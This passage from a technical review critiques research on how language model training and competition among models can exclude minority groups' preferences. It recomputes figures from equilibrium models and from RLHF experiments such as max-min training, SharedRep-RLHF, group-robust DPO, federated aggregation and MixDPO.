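| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
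| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

With two models and no consistency penalty, R's weight equals its population share. As the penalty grows, both models' weight shifts to P and Q, which agree with each other. R's weight drops below the 0.05 threshold when k_I reaches about 1.57 and is zero when k_I is 2 or higher, although R is still the largest group.

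A single model shifts its weight away from R much more abruptly. It puts all its weight on R until k_I reaches 0.1, and none from 1/3 onward. With eleven models, R keeps some weight until k_I reaches 17, because each model also gains by differing from the other ten.

Small groups can also lose nearly all their weight when attention has too much influence. With two models, no consistency penalty and k_D still at 1, the weights of P and Q fall below 0.05 once k_A passes 8.5 and reach zero at k_A = 10.

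### The datasets and the survey

Wang and colleagues computed equilibria for three collections of group models. Two of the collections used models from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on text from different communities. It trained six copies on POLITICS, a dataset of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning writing from news outlets and Reddit. It trained others on CultureBank, a collection of descriptions of cultural norms, with one model per continent. Wang and colleagues used five of these continent models.

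To produce answers that reflect a whole population, *Modular Pluralism* averaged its models' results with fixed weights, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. Wang and colleagues let the models choose the weights instead.

The third collection covers the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Here the team trained its own models on text associated with each trait, starting from eight base models. Two of these, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

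Wang and colleagues used survey questions from OpinionQA to get values for a and C. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced this dataset, which draws on 15 Pew Research Center polls, each with about 100 multiple-choice questions and typically thousands of respondents across the United States. The team gave each group model a question and one of its answer options, then recorded the probability the model assigned to that option. The discrepancy between two groups is the average difference between their models' probabilities.

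They then fixed one coefficient at 1, varied the other two over a logarithmic grid, and computed each group's interior weight at every point. They mapped the results for each group, marking the area where the weight is below 0.05 and leaving areas with no interior equilibrium blank.

### The three observations

Exclusion is systematic, usually filling large connected regions or stable bands on the maps instead of scattered points. The excluded group depends on the base model, even when the training text is the same. Neuroticism is excluded over broad regions with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, conscientiousness with the DeepSeek model, and openness with a model labelled Qwen3-7B. On CultureBank, North America is the main group excluded. Europe is excluded over a smaller area, near the points where the interior equilibrium ceases to exist, and Africa, Asia and South America keep their weights.

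The North American result is odd because every survey respondent lives in the United States. Either the North American model matched American answers less well than the models for other continents did, or its discordance outweighed the match. It is doubtful that any of the regional models fits the survey well, because *Modular Pluralism* found that replacing its political models with regional ones made the combined system match OpinionQA responses less well.

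Wang and colleagues call the second observation "the tyranny of the middle". Groups keep their weight most reliably if they are moderately popular and moderately consistent with the others. A strong consistency penalty removes the most discordant group over wide areas, while a strong attention reward removes the least popular one, typically in a thin band. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, neuroticism has the highest attention value and the highest discordance of the five traits, and a high k_I drives its weight towards zero. Agreeableness never falls below the threshold when k_A and k_I vary. Wang and colleagues conclude that even a majority group can be excluded if it is inconsistent enough with the rest.

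The remaining observation is that reasoning models have larger areas of exclusion. The paper's table averages over the five traits and over three sets of maps, one for each coefficient held at 1:

| Base model | Type | Exclusion | Conditional exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Non-reasoning | 0.510% | 1.128% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Reasoning | 4.535% | 5.040% |
| Qwen3-7B | Non-reasoning | 0.210% | 0.231% |
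| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Non-reasoning | 0.208% | 0.223% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 3.721% | 4.068% |

Exclusion is the share of the grid where a trait has an interior weight below 0.05. Conditional exclusion is that share divided by the share of the grid where an interior equilibrium exists.

These numbers fit poorly with the claim that exclusion is not rare. If exclusion averages 0.21% over 15 maps, it can cover at most about 3% of any one map, and only if the other 14 have none. On the Big Five data, only the two reasoning models in the table have large areas of exclusion by this measure.

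### A penalty for being different

The objections in this part and the next three follow from the paper's formulas and published figures, but Wang and colleagues do not raise them.

A model that follows only group g is perfectly consistent in the ordinary sense, because all its answers come from one source, but it still incurs a penalty of k_I times the group's discordance, C_gg. In the case of P, Q and R, the penalty is 1.0 · k_I for following only R, 0.6 · k_I for following only P, and 0.35 · k_I for splitting the weight evenly between P and Q. The formula therefore already penalizes discordant groups, so it is no surprise that a high k_I removes them. The computations show how large the penalty has to be before a popular group loses its weight.

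Multiplying out the penalty gives a simpler expression for it:

k_I · (sum over pairs g, h of C_gh (w_g + w_h)²)

Each pair of groups adds its discrepancy times the square of its combined weight to the penalty. With only two groups, the combined weight is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every mixture and does not affect the models' choices. R's exclusion therefore depends on treating P and Q as separate groups. If a researcher merged them into one group with 60% of the population, R would keep its weight of 0.40 in the two-model game at every value of k_I.

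A penalty on disagreement within the mixture would omit the entries C_gg and keep only the discrepancies between different groups. Following any single group would then incur no penalty. A lone model would give R all its weight at every value of k_I, because R brings the most attention, and would exclude P and Q instead. Which groups are excluded therefore depends on how the modeller defines "inconsistent".

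The paper includes the entries C_gg, which keeps the payoff concave. Without them, a model that mixes two groups could always get at least as high a payoff by moving their combined weight onto one group, so the interior formula would no longer describe the models' best choices.

The penalty also has a reasonable interpretation, in which k_I measures the conflict a model provokes by expressing the views of a group that others disagree with. A model with R's opinions might indeed do worse on a platform that penalizes arguments. But under this interpretation the number of people who disagree should matter, and C_gg adds up discrepancies without regard to group size. Weighting each discrepancy by the other group's population share gives R a discordance of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30 and P a discordance of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. R is still more discordant than P, but the ratio falls from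 1.7 to 1.3.

A low weight tends to hurt the groups that this penalty removes, because a discordant group by definition has few close neighbours to represent it. If both models split their weight evenly between P and Q, the mixture is only 0.05 away from each of those groups but between 0.45 and 0.5 away from R. A small group that loses its weight for lack of attention may still have a close neighbour.

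### Attention measured by survey answers

In the definition of the game, a_g is a share of the population, but in the experiments it is an average over survey questions. According to the paper's appendix, the team calculated the value for each question by multiplying the group model's probability for each option by the share of respondents who picked that option, then adding up the products.

This measures how well a group model agrees with American survey respondents in general. When the paper calls neuroticism the most prevalent trait, it means that the model trained on neurotic text overlaps most with the respondents' answers. The overlap doesn't measure how many people are neurotic. The formula can exclude even a majority group, as the example of R shows for the largest group, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate this for a real majority.

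The five personality traits don't divide a population into separate groups, because everyone has some degree of each. Even in the political and regional collections, the "groups" are bodies of text. A model trained on left-leaning news articles captures what those outlets publish, which may differ greatly from what their readers would choose when comparing two answers.

Adding up products also favours overconfidence. Suppose 60% of respondents answer yes and 40% answer no. A group model that predicts these proportions exactly scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that is certain of yes scores higher, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, although it gives no probability to the answer that 40% of respondents chose. Fine-tuning can change how confident a model is as well as which answers it prefers, so part of the difference in attention between two groups may come from confidence rather than popularity.

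Confidence also affects the discrepancies. Two models that favour the same options, one firmly and one weakly, have a positive discrepancy, as would two models trained on the same group's text from different random starting points. This may help explain why the excluded trait changes with the base model while the training text stays the same, because neuroticism's discordance in the formula depends on how a particular network learned from the text.

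### The cases left out of the exclusion rate

When no interior equilibrium exists, there is always an equilibrium in which all the models choose the same mixture and some group gets a weight of exactly zero. This is because games in which all players have the same concave payoff always have an equilibrium with identical choices, and here it can't be an interior one. A weight of zero is more severe exclusion than a weight of 0.04, yet these points don't count towards the exclusion rate. Wang and colleagues say they leave them out because zero weights make exclusion inevitable there, and they want to learn how to avoid it. That is a good reason to report these cases separately, but a comparison between models should still include them.

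The two-model case with P, Q and R shows how much difference the omission can make. Suppose a researcher varies k_I from 0.01 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. R has a positive weight below 0.05 on 2.6% of that range, where k_I is between 1.57 and 2, and has no weight on another 42%. The paper's method would give an exclusion rate of 2.6% and a conditional rate of 4.6%, although R is below the 0.05 threshold on 45% of the range.

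The published table can be used to estimate how often this happened in the experiments. Conditional exclusion is exclusion divided by the share of the grid with an interior equilibrium, so dividing the first column (exclusion) by the second (conditional exclusion) gives that share. For Qwen3-4B, the share is 0.510/1.128, or 45%, so about 55% of the grid has no interior equilibrium. For its reasoning version, the share is 4.535/5.040, or 90%, so about 10% has none.

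To compare the models, we want the share of the grid on which at least one trait falls below 0.05, including the points where a trait gets nothing. The published exclusion figure is an average over five traits. If the excluded areas for the five traits coincide, the share of the grid with a small positive weight for some trait equals that average. If they never overlap, it is five times the average. Adding the points with no interior equilibrium gives a range for each model:

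| Base model | No interior equilibrium | Some trait below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 55–57% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 10% | 15–33% |
| Qwen3-7B | 9% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7% | 7–8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9% | 12–27% |

This reverses the comparison between the two 4B models. The non-reasoning version leaves some trait below the threshold on more than half of the grid, while the reasoning version does so on at most a third. Among the 7B models, the reasoning model still has the most exclusion. The estimate assumes that the team divided overall averages, as its definition implies, rather than each map's figures separately.

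These percentages also depend on the limits of the grid. Extending the axes to more extreme coefficients would have increased the share of each map where one incentive dominates. A figure of 4.5% is therefore not the chance that a real platform would exclude someone.

### What "reasoning" means in this comparison

The evidence on reasoning models comes from two such models. In the 4B pair, the non-reasoning label given to Qwen3-4B is doubtful. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the original Qwen3 models combine a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode in one network, and the smaller ones learned from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B is therefore a hybrid. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its counterpart, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, lacks the switch between modes. The two models differ in their later training, but both have learned to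 reason.

It's also unclear which model the 7B comparison used. The label is "Qwen3-7B", but the Qwen Team lists dense models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The label may be a mistake for the 8B model.

None of the models did any reasoning in the experiment. The team supplied a question together with an answer and read off a probability, without letting the model write anything first. The reasoning models' larger excluded areas must therefore come from how their networks assign probabilities after fine-tuning, perhaps from their confidence. We can't tell from these results whether a model that reasons before answering would treat groups differently.

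### Diversity as a remedy

Wang and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that exclusion depends on incentives, which a platform can change. Their example is conscientiousness with the DeepSeek model. When k_D is 0, the trait falls below the threshold over a sizeable area of the map, and when k_D is 1, most of that area disappears. They suggest that platforms adjust how they rank posts, allocate exposure or make recommendations, and use the maps to check beforehand whether a new rule would push any group below the threshold.

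In the two-model game with k_A at 1 and k_I at 2, R has no weight when the diversity reward, k_D, is 1. Its weight rises to 0.11 when k_D is 2, to 0.22 when k_D is 5, and to 0.27 when k_D is 10. R also has a weight of 0.27 with eleven models and a k_D of 1. In the interior formula, the number of models, M, and k_D appear only as the product (M − 1)k_D, so raising the diversity reward has the same effect there as adding models.

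R's weight never exceeds one third, however large the product becomes, even though R makes up 40% of the population. The diversity term does not depend on population shares, so it pulls the weights towards equality. It would pull the weight of a group with 1% of the population towards one third as well. Some people would welcome this protection for small groups, but it does not make a group's influence proportional to its size.

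With a single model, the diversity term disappears because there are no other models to differ from. The remedy is therefore unavailable in the case that most theory on pooled preferences addresses, where one developer trains one model for everybody. That developer would have to add another term, such as a minimum weight or a welfare floor for each group.

Rewarding difference can also lead models to divide the groups between them. The interior formula can't represent this because it gives every model the same mixture. In the two-model game with all three coefficients at 1, the formula gives R a weight of 0.14 in both models. But in another equilibrium, one model gives R a weight of 0.43 and the other gives it 0. This second equilibrium seems more likely. If one model starts with a weight of 0.15 for R instead of 0.14 and the two take turns choosing their best mixture, with P and Q treated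 alike, they reach 0.43 and 0 after six moves.

Whether R counts as excluded then depends on who can use which model. Wang and colleagues call a group excluded only if all the models ignore it. By that definition R is better off in the divided equilibrium, but a member of R whose employer or phone supplies only the other model is worse off. The divided equilibrium is on the boundary because one weight is zero, so it is also a counterexample to the paper's remark that boundary equilibria make exclusion inevitable.

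*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents another equilibrium model, in which writers each have a preferred style and decide how far to adopt a language model's style. If a writer's conformity is c, between 0 and 1, their long-run style is (1 − c) times their preferred style plus c times the language model's. The paper proves that self-interested writers conform at least as much as would be best for everyone together, so diversity and total welfare are no higher than they would be at that best level, and possibly lower. Its players are human writers and the language model stays fixed, so it doesn't confirm the results of Wang and colleagues, but it gives a reason to doubt that individual incentives alone will maintain enough diversity.

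Setting k_D for a real platform would first require knowing the other two coefficients, which *LLM Active Alignment* doesn't estimate for any platform. Companies don't publish how much attention or conflict is worth to them, and a change in a ranking rule could easily shift several coefficients at once. The equilibrium weights come from solving the equations. Wang and colleagues trained models for individual groups, but they did not train any model to follow those weights or observe how models on a platform respond to incentives.

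## Training experiments with groups of known preferences

Several teams have studied how shared training affects groups by training models on preference data from groups whose tastes the researchers mostly chose themselves. Because they know what each group wants, they can change a group's share of the data and check how well the trained model serves it.

These experiments measure how well a model serves each group much better than how much the group's data influences the model. A group is under-served if it gets worse answers than the model could have given it. It has near-zero influence if removing its data would leave the model practically unchanged. None of the papers below reports a training run that tests for near-zero influence.

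### Positive reviews and short reviews

Chakraborty and colleagues ran an early test in 2024 with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. They simulated two groups with different preferences. The majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, with its choices made by a program that scores sentiment. The minority supplied the other 20% and preferred short reviews, with its choices made by a length rule. The team fitted one reward model to all the comparisons and trained GPT-2 against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. The trained model wrote very positive reviews, but they were longer than the minority wanted.

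The groups did not disagree about anything, although the paper presents this as evidence for its impossibility bound. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short positive review would have satisfied both. If indifferent raters pick at random, the pooled preference for a short positive review over a long positive one is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The short review should therefore get the higher score, and a small KL penalty would magnify its lead. If the reference model writes both equally often, the policy at β = 0.1 should write about 58 short positive reviews for every long positive one.

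Accurate pooled training would have given the minority what it wanted. The minority was probably under-served because the reward model learned the group's weaker signal poorly, or because PPO did not optimize for that signal enough. We can infer little from this result about groups that want opposite things.

### Simulated users in ratios from 1:1 to 10:1

The team's larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played the users, following a different preference prompt for each group. The researchers then varied the ratio of majority to minority users and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

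| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted by training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs between the first two rows. When the minority makes up a third of the users, predictions of its preferences are already no better than chance, and shrinking it to a tenth lowers accuracy by only another seven points. This fits the theory of pooling, in which the larger of two opposed groups already determines the ranking of the answers when it outnumbers the smaller 2:1.

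The last column weights the two accuracies by the groups' shares of the training data, whereas the paper's totals weight them equally. A developer who tested the reward model on the same mix of users it learned from would see accuracy of 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1, and would have no reason to suspect that minority accuracy had fallen by 28 points.

At 42% accuracy, the reward model more often than not gives the higher score to the answer the minority rejected, which is serious under-service. It may also be near-zero influence, but to establish that we would need the minority's accuracy under a reward model trained on the majority alone. If that were also 42%, the minority's data would have made no difference to how well the model predicts the minority's choices.

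### Max-min training

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first sorts users into groups, because developers rarely know which group each user belongs to. The algorithm starts with one reward model per group and assigns each user to the model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability. It then refits each model to its assigned users and repeats both steps. In the Tulu2 experiment, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

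The second stage trains the policy with the max-min objective, so each step raises the reward of the group that is currently worst off. With GPT-2, the method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

For Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model on 50 prompts. The table gives the trained model's win rate as judged by each group's preferences, with the majority first, for three pairs of groups:

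| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

At 10:1, the win rates for all three minorities fall below 50%, so preference training may have left them slightly worse off than the original model did. A win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points, so no single figure here is convincing, but the direction is the same in all three pairs.

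The max-min models apparently learned from users split evenly between the two groups, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, max-min raised the minorities' win rates by 8, 2 and 3 points without lowering the majorities'. Its much larger advantage over the 10:1 row reflects both the method and the better-balanced data. The experiment therefore leaves open whether max-min works when the minority is small, which is when a developer would most want it.

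### Small minorities and shared traits

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) tested this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by repeating the film-review experiment with max-min training and minority shares from 1% to 20%. The minority's scores got worse as its share of the data fell, and they came close to the majority's only when that share was about 20%.

Max-min training removes group size from the objective, but size still affects the reward models. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so its error bound is larger for a small group, as in GLHF. Training can then optimize the policy for a reward model that misrepresents the small group's preferences.

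The proposed solution, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups judge responses by the same few traits but care about them to different degrees. It gives group g the reward

r_g(x, y) = c₁t₁(x, y) + c₂t₂(x, y) + … + c_K t_K(x, y)

where t₁ to t_K are the trait scores and c₁ to c_K are the group's own coefficients, which are never negative and add up to one. All the groups' comparisons help the network learn how to score traits. A small group's comparisons then only have to determine its few coefficients.

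Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for this method that depends on the total amount of data but not on how much the group itself contributed. The bound can't be right as stated, because nothing would determine the coefficients of a group that supplied no comparisons. The weaker claim, that sharing makes small groups easier to learn, is plausible when tastes overlap, but the method should help much less when they don't. Coefficients can't be negative, so a group that wants long answers needs a separate trait from a group that wants short ones, and the network can learn that trait only from the group's own data.

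The groups in the experiments did overlap. In the film-review test, which used GPT-2 again, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. In the other test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved school mathematics problems. The majority valued brevity (80%) and correctness (20%), and the minority valued solutions that proceed through guiding questions (80%) and correctness (20%). The table gives the minority's average score. The benchmark is a max-min policy trained on the groups' true rewards:

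| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Benchmark | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing traits helped at every share in the review test, and most at 1%. In the mathematics test it helped up to a share of 10%, above which ordinary max-min did better. At a 5% share, max-min answers beat the benchmark's on 5% of problems, while shared-trait answers did so on 25%. The paper's headline gain of 20 points comes from this difference. At a 20% share, max-min led by 9 points.

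Some of the mathematics results are hard to explain by the minority's share of the data. Under max-min, the minority did better with 1% of the data than with 5%, and under the shared method its score fell slightly as it supplied more data. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, so they probably leave out differences between training runs.

The minority is under-served in every row, but its scores don't show whether it had almost no influence. Part of the score rewards something the majority also wants, such as brevity in the reviews, so a minority with no influence would still earn some of those points. Under max-min, a minority can also have a great deal of weight and still score low because its reward is poorly estimated, as in the 5% result in mathematics, where it scored 0.14.

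### Groups that were behind before preference training

Data share and pooling are not the only reasons a group ends up badly served. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2024 conference, found evidence of another when they applied the worst-group idea to DPO. (The paper shortens the method's name to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimisation.) Their method needs no separate reward models. It keeps a weight for every group and, after drawing an example from group g, makes the update

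new weight of g ∝ old weight × exp(η · loss · N/N_g)

where η is a step size, N is the size of the whole dataset and N_g is the number of examples from the group. The weights of all groups are then rescaled to add up to one, and the group's weight multiplies the size of the next change to the policy. Groups with persistently high losses gain weight. Small groups come up less often, and the factor N/N_g compensates for that.

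In a simulation with artificial rewards and 300 comparisons, the researchers created two groups that differed in size, in how hard their preferences were to learn, or in both. They compared their robust method with ordinary training and with a simpler correction that weights examples by the inverse of group size. When the groups differed in both respects, the robust method clearly had the lowest worst-group loss. The simpler correction did worse because it adjusts only for size, and hard-to-learn preferences can also raise a group's loss.

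The team then trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as preferred and another random answer as rejected. The prompt named the country, so the model could give each country a different answer. The countries therefore competed only for the capacity of one network.

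Two countries, which Ramesh and colleagues call groups 2 and 5, still did worse than the others. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Both were already behind when preference training began, and the researchers conclude that the original Gemma model was bad at predicting these countries' answers. The robust method gave the two countries more weight and improved the worst group's loss and accuracy, averaged over five runs.

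A developer who saw only the final scores might blame pooling for a weakness that came from the model's original training text. Adding data from the worst-served country might not help much, since a lack of data was apparently not the problem. The test also does not detect exclusion within countries. If 55% of Egyptians choose one answer and 45% another, the training data records only the first as a winner.

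Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when groups are equal in size and difficulty, and that improving the worst group's performance can lower the average or the best group's performance.

### Average, minimum and adaptive weighting on survey data

Max-min concentrates each update on one group, so researchers have looked for a compromise between it and a plain average. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several rules for combining groups' scores in a federated setting, where each group keeps its data on its own computers. A central server generates answers, each group's local predictor scores them, and the server combines the scores into one reward for PPO. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, and the model,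 Gemma-2-2B, had to give one set of percentages, or one ranking of the options, for all countries.

The average rule counts every country equally. The minimum rule uses only the lowest score for each answer. The adaptive rule keeps a running average h_g of each group's past scores and sets

weight of g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

so a group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times its weight. When the groups' scores are similar enough, the rule switches to a plain average. The test for this is a fairness index that equals 1 when all groups score alike, and the December 2025 study set the threshold at 0.9.

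That threshold spoiled part of the comparison. Before PPO began, the index was already 0.98 or 0.97 on the two measures the paper recommends for the percentage task, so the adaptive rule was probably a plain average throughout. Its published results are almost identical to the average rule's. With one of these measures as the reward, the model's answers were at a distance of 0.05 from the typical country and 0.06 from the worst-served country under the average, minimum and adaptive rules alike.

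In the ranking task, the rules did produce different scores. With a reward for placing options in the right positions, the adaptive rule had the highest average score (0.61, against 0.58 for the average rule and 0.53 for the minimum). But the average rule did best for the worst-served country, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.45 and 0.44 for the other two. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its results table lists that figure as the average score.

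In April 2026 the same team published a revised method. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99, so the adaptive weights stayed active for longer, and tested three models. They added OpinionQA, where the groups are American demographic groups such as Protestants, men and people with high incomes. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and each cell gives the worst group's score followed by the average over groups:

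| Task | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, percentages | Gemma-2-2B | 0.812, 0.839 | 0.808, 0.834 | 0.843, 0.861 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.802, 0.826 | 0.801, 0.826 | 0.834, 0.848 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.706, 0.726 | 0.786, 0.810 | 0.809, 0.824 |
| Countries, rankings | Gemma-2-2B | 0.359, 0.469 | 0.420, 0.475 | 0.461, 0.511 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417, 0.526 | 0.431, 0.451 | 0.487, 0.536 |
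| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353, 0.416 | 0.409, 0.422 | 0.429, 0.442 |
| US groups, rankings | Gemma-2-2B | 0.309, 0.518 | 0.312, 0.500 | 0.315, 0.503 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270, 0.475 | 0.294, 0.434 | 0.285, 0.499 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210, 0.424 | 0.237, 0.428 | 0.230, 0.450 |

For countries, the adaptive rule has the highest average and worst-group scores with every model. The headline improvement of "up to 28%" for the worst group matches Gemma's rise from 0.359 to 0.461. For US groups, the advantage is smaller. The minimum rule does better for the worst group with two of the three models, and the average rule has the higher average with Gemma. When the smallest model predicted percentages for US groups, the minimum rule also had the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780. The study doesn't report repeated runs, so some of the narrow differences may be due to chance.

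The minimum rule fails to help the worst group surprisingly often. One likely reason is that it works answer by answer, raising whichever group scores lowest on each question, which may not be the group with the lowest average. Max-min training in its original sense uses group averages.

In the percentage task, the worst-served country trails the average by a modest 0.03 or less. The US rankings are more worrying. A random ranking of four options would score 0.25 on average, so the worst-served group under Qwen gets answers no better than guesses, even though the average rule gave it the same weight as every other group.

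The harm to the worst group sometimes came from fine-tuning done before preference training. Srewa and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the most frequent answer across all groups before running PPO. For Gemma's country rankings, this step lowered the worst country's score from 0.434 to 0.329, and PPO with the average rule recovered only part of the loss. On the US rankings, the worst group under Gemma scored 0.318 after fine-tuning, and none of the three rules improved on that.

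The paper's fairness index is also a poor guide to which countries lose. Under the minimum rule, Gemma's index in the percentage task rose from 0.940 to 0.9995, which implies that the typical spread between countries on a single question fell from about 0.20 to 0.02. But the worst country's average shortfall grew from 0.007 to 0.026. The differences were much smaller after PPO, but the same country apparently kept losing, whereas before PPO different countries had lost on different questions.

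These studies can't show how a group's share affects its exclusion, because every group counts equally at the start. The predictors' estimates of public opinion also serve as the correct answers in both training and testing. The countries may not disagree much. The December study says its dataset may be "relatively conducive to cross-group alignment".

### Varying the strength of preferences

*MixDPO*, which replaces DPO's single strength of preference with a distribution, needs no group labels. It learns the distribution during training by lowering this loss:

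loss = − average of log E[σ(s · Δ)]

where s is the strength of preference, which ordinary DPO fixes at one value, Δ is the difference in log ratios between the chosen and the rejected response, and E is the average over the distribution of s.

Since s is always positive, the method can represent people who care about the same qualities to different degrees but not people who want opposite ones. The paper acknowledges this limitation. In the mortgage example, the direct answer still comes first. Spreading the strengths out while keeping their average the same pushes the policy further towards the majority. If raters split 90 to 10 and s is fixed at 0.1, the best-fitting Δ is 22. If s is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, it is 69, because weak preferences then account for the dissent, and matching the split requires a larger gap in favour of the majority's answer.

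The researchers tested two distributions, log-normal and gamma, on real people's preferences, so unlike in the simulations, nobody fixed the groups' tastes in advance. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of a fine-tuned model that had no preference training:

| Dataset | Model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
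| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Both versions beat DPO on PRISM, which has over 1,500 raters and was designed to capture differences in values. On the more uniform Anthropic data, the gamma version scored 11 and 17 points below DPO. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method naturally returns to ordinary DPO when preferences are homogeneous. The log-normal version is the safer choice because it never did noticeably worse than DPO.

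The researchers measured the preference margin for each group, which is how much more log probability the model gives to the response a rater chose than to the one they rejected. Under ordinary DPO, education groups with few raters tended to have smaller margins. On PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, both versions of MixDPO raised the average margin across age, gender, education and employment groups.

Larger margins don't necessarily mean that more people get what they want. A margin grows whenever training pushes probabilities further apart, even if the model ranks no additional pairs correctly, and the 90 to 10 example shows why MixDPO might have this effect. The share of each group's comparisons that the model ranks correctly would better measure how well it serves that group. The results show that DPO somewhat under-serves small education groups, but not whether any group's influence is near zero.

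### Three equal groups and a baseline below chance

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report in August 2026 that averaging preferences makes majorities dominate. Their simulation has 60 artificial raters in three groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical responses. The raters followed their group's taste 80% or 85% of the time and produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers compared one pooled reward model with a method that first sorts raters into three clusters and fits a reward model to each:

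| Group's label in the paper | Pooled accuracy | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0, "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1, "majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2, "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Each group had 20 raters, so group size does not explain why the pooled model served one group better.

The overall baseline accuracy of 46.9% is an even bigger problem. A reward model that has learned the pooled preference picks the side most raters took on each pair, so it should be right at least half the time. The baseline therefore failed to learn even the average preference. Every reward model was a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the text, trained on a few hundred comparisons, which could easily be too few. The separate models did learn something, and sorting the raters seems to have made the task easier.

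The difference in accuracy between groups may be mostly noise. A quarter of the raters were reserved for testing, which gives about 80 test comparisons per group. With samples of that size, the best and worst of three groups would typically differ by about nine points even if their true accuracy were the same. The paper reports that separate models cut the gap from 15.9 to 9.6 points, so the remaining gap is about what chance would produce, and the original gap isn't far above that.

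The researchers also didn't train a policy, so the experiment can't show what any group would have received from a language model, let alone whether pooling left that group with near-zero influence.

### What two simulated groups leave untested

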